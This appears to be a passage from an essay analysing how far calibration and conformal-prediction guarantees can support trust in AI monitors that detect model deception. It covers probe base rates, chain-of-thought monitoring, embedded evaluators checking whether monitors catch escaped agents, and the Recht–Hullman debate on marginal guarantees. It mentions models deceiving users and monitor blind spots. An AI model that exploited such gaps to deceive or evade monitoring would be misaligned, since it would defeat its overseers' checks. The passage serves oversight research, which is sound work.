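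The absence of alarms is weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is deceiving its user in a given task, and the probe flags 70% of deceptive tasks and 5% of honest ones. If the probe doesn't flag the task, the probability of deception falls only to about 0.3%. A thousand tasks without an alarm may add little evidence, because a probe that misses one kind of deception will probably miss it every time. The 70% detection rate might also not hold for a model that does harm for other reasons, like Haralambiev's "Fanatic".

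Developers can make a more limited claim by showing that a model can't carry out a dangerous plan without writing down its reasoning, then monitoring what it writes, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes. This approach covers one specified danger, and the paper says that ruling out one dangerous action doesn't make a complete safety case.

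Outside evaluators are beginning to test claims about monitors directly. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally and whether they would detect an agent that had escaped the company's control. A false-alarm certificate doesn't establish either claim. They call the first one "coverage", which is unrelated to statistical coverage.

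### Are marginal guarantees worth having?

Bellotti and Zhao argue that conformal prediction can make AI more trustworthy because users can compare its stated confidence with outcomes. People who know how reliable a system is are less likely to trust it too much or too little, and regulators get a figure they can test. This argument is strongest when the figure applies to many similar decisions. Their summary of AI risks lists no conformal remedy for security problems or for systems that pursue the wrong objective. These are the risks at issue in the most ambitious claims about activation monitors.

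Critics doubt that the coverage figure gives decision-makers what they need. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman discusses three objections from the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht. The first is that an average over cases gives little information about the case at hand. The second is that acting on predictions changes the data, which undermines exchangeability. The third is that if people can correct a bad decision later, it hardly matters whether the prediction set was right.

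The first objection is serious for a patient or for someone whose request the company wrongly blocks, but less so for a review team, whose workload is a total over all cases. Hullman also warns critics against assuming that every conformal method offers only the simplest average guarantee, since some methods guarantee coverage for chosen groups or classes. These methods answer part of the objection, but only for groups with enough calibration data.

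Recht's point about correction applies to false alarms, because a reviewer can release a request after a delay, but not to a missed attack that causes permanent damage. One of Hullman's readers makes a similar reply about medicine, where the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones. But an average error rate is also least reassuring when a single error can't be undone, so this reply doesn't support relying on the marginal guarantee. The guarantee is most useful between these extremes, for errors such as false alarms that are tolerable individually but harmful in large numbers.

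Prediction sets with only one label can be wrong half the time even when overall coverage is 95%, as in the earlier example of counterfactuals. Another reader objects that people will misread these sets as being right 95% of the time. People may likewise assume that 95% of alarms are genuine when the false-alarm rate is 5%, although in the company's case 99.9% of alarms are false.

Hullman replies that the value of a prediction set depends on how people use it and what they would use instead. Some evidence comes from a randomised trial described in the comments, in which people did better with conformal sets, whose size varies with the model's uncertainty, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. The improvement must therefore have come from the varying size rather than the guarantee.

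Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, is similarly cautious, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

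Lindsey's position suggests, contrary to Recht, that an imperfect monitor can be worth running if it catches something the other monitors miss, but it also implies, contrary to the advocates, that calibration is not enough if the signal is unreliable. Outsiders cannot easily assess "not reliable enough" without numbers. The advocates can reasonably reply that a developer could state in advance which detection rate, at what false-alarm budget and on which new attacks, would justify relying more heavily on the monitor, and let an independent evaluator run the test.
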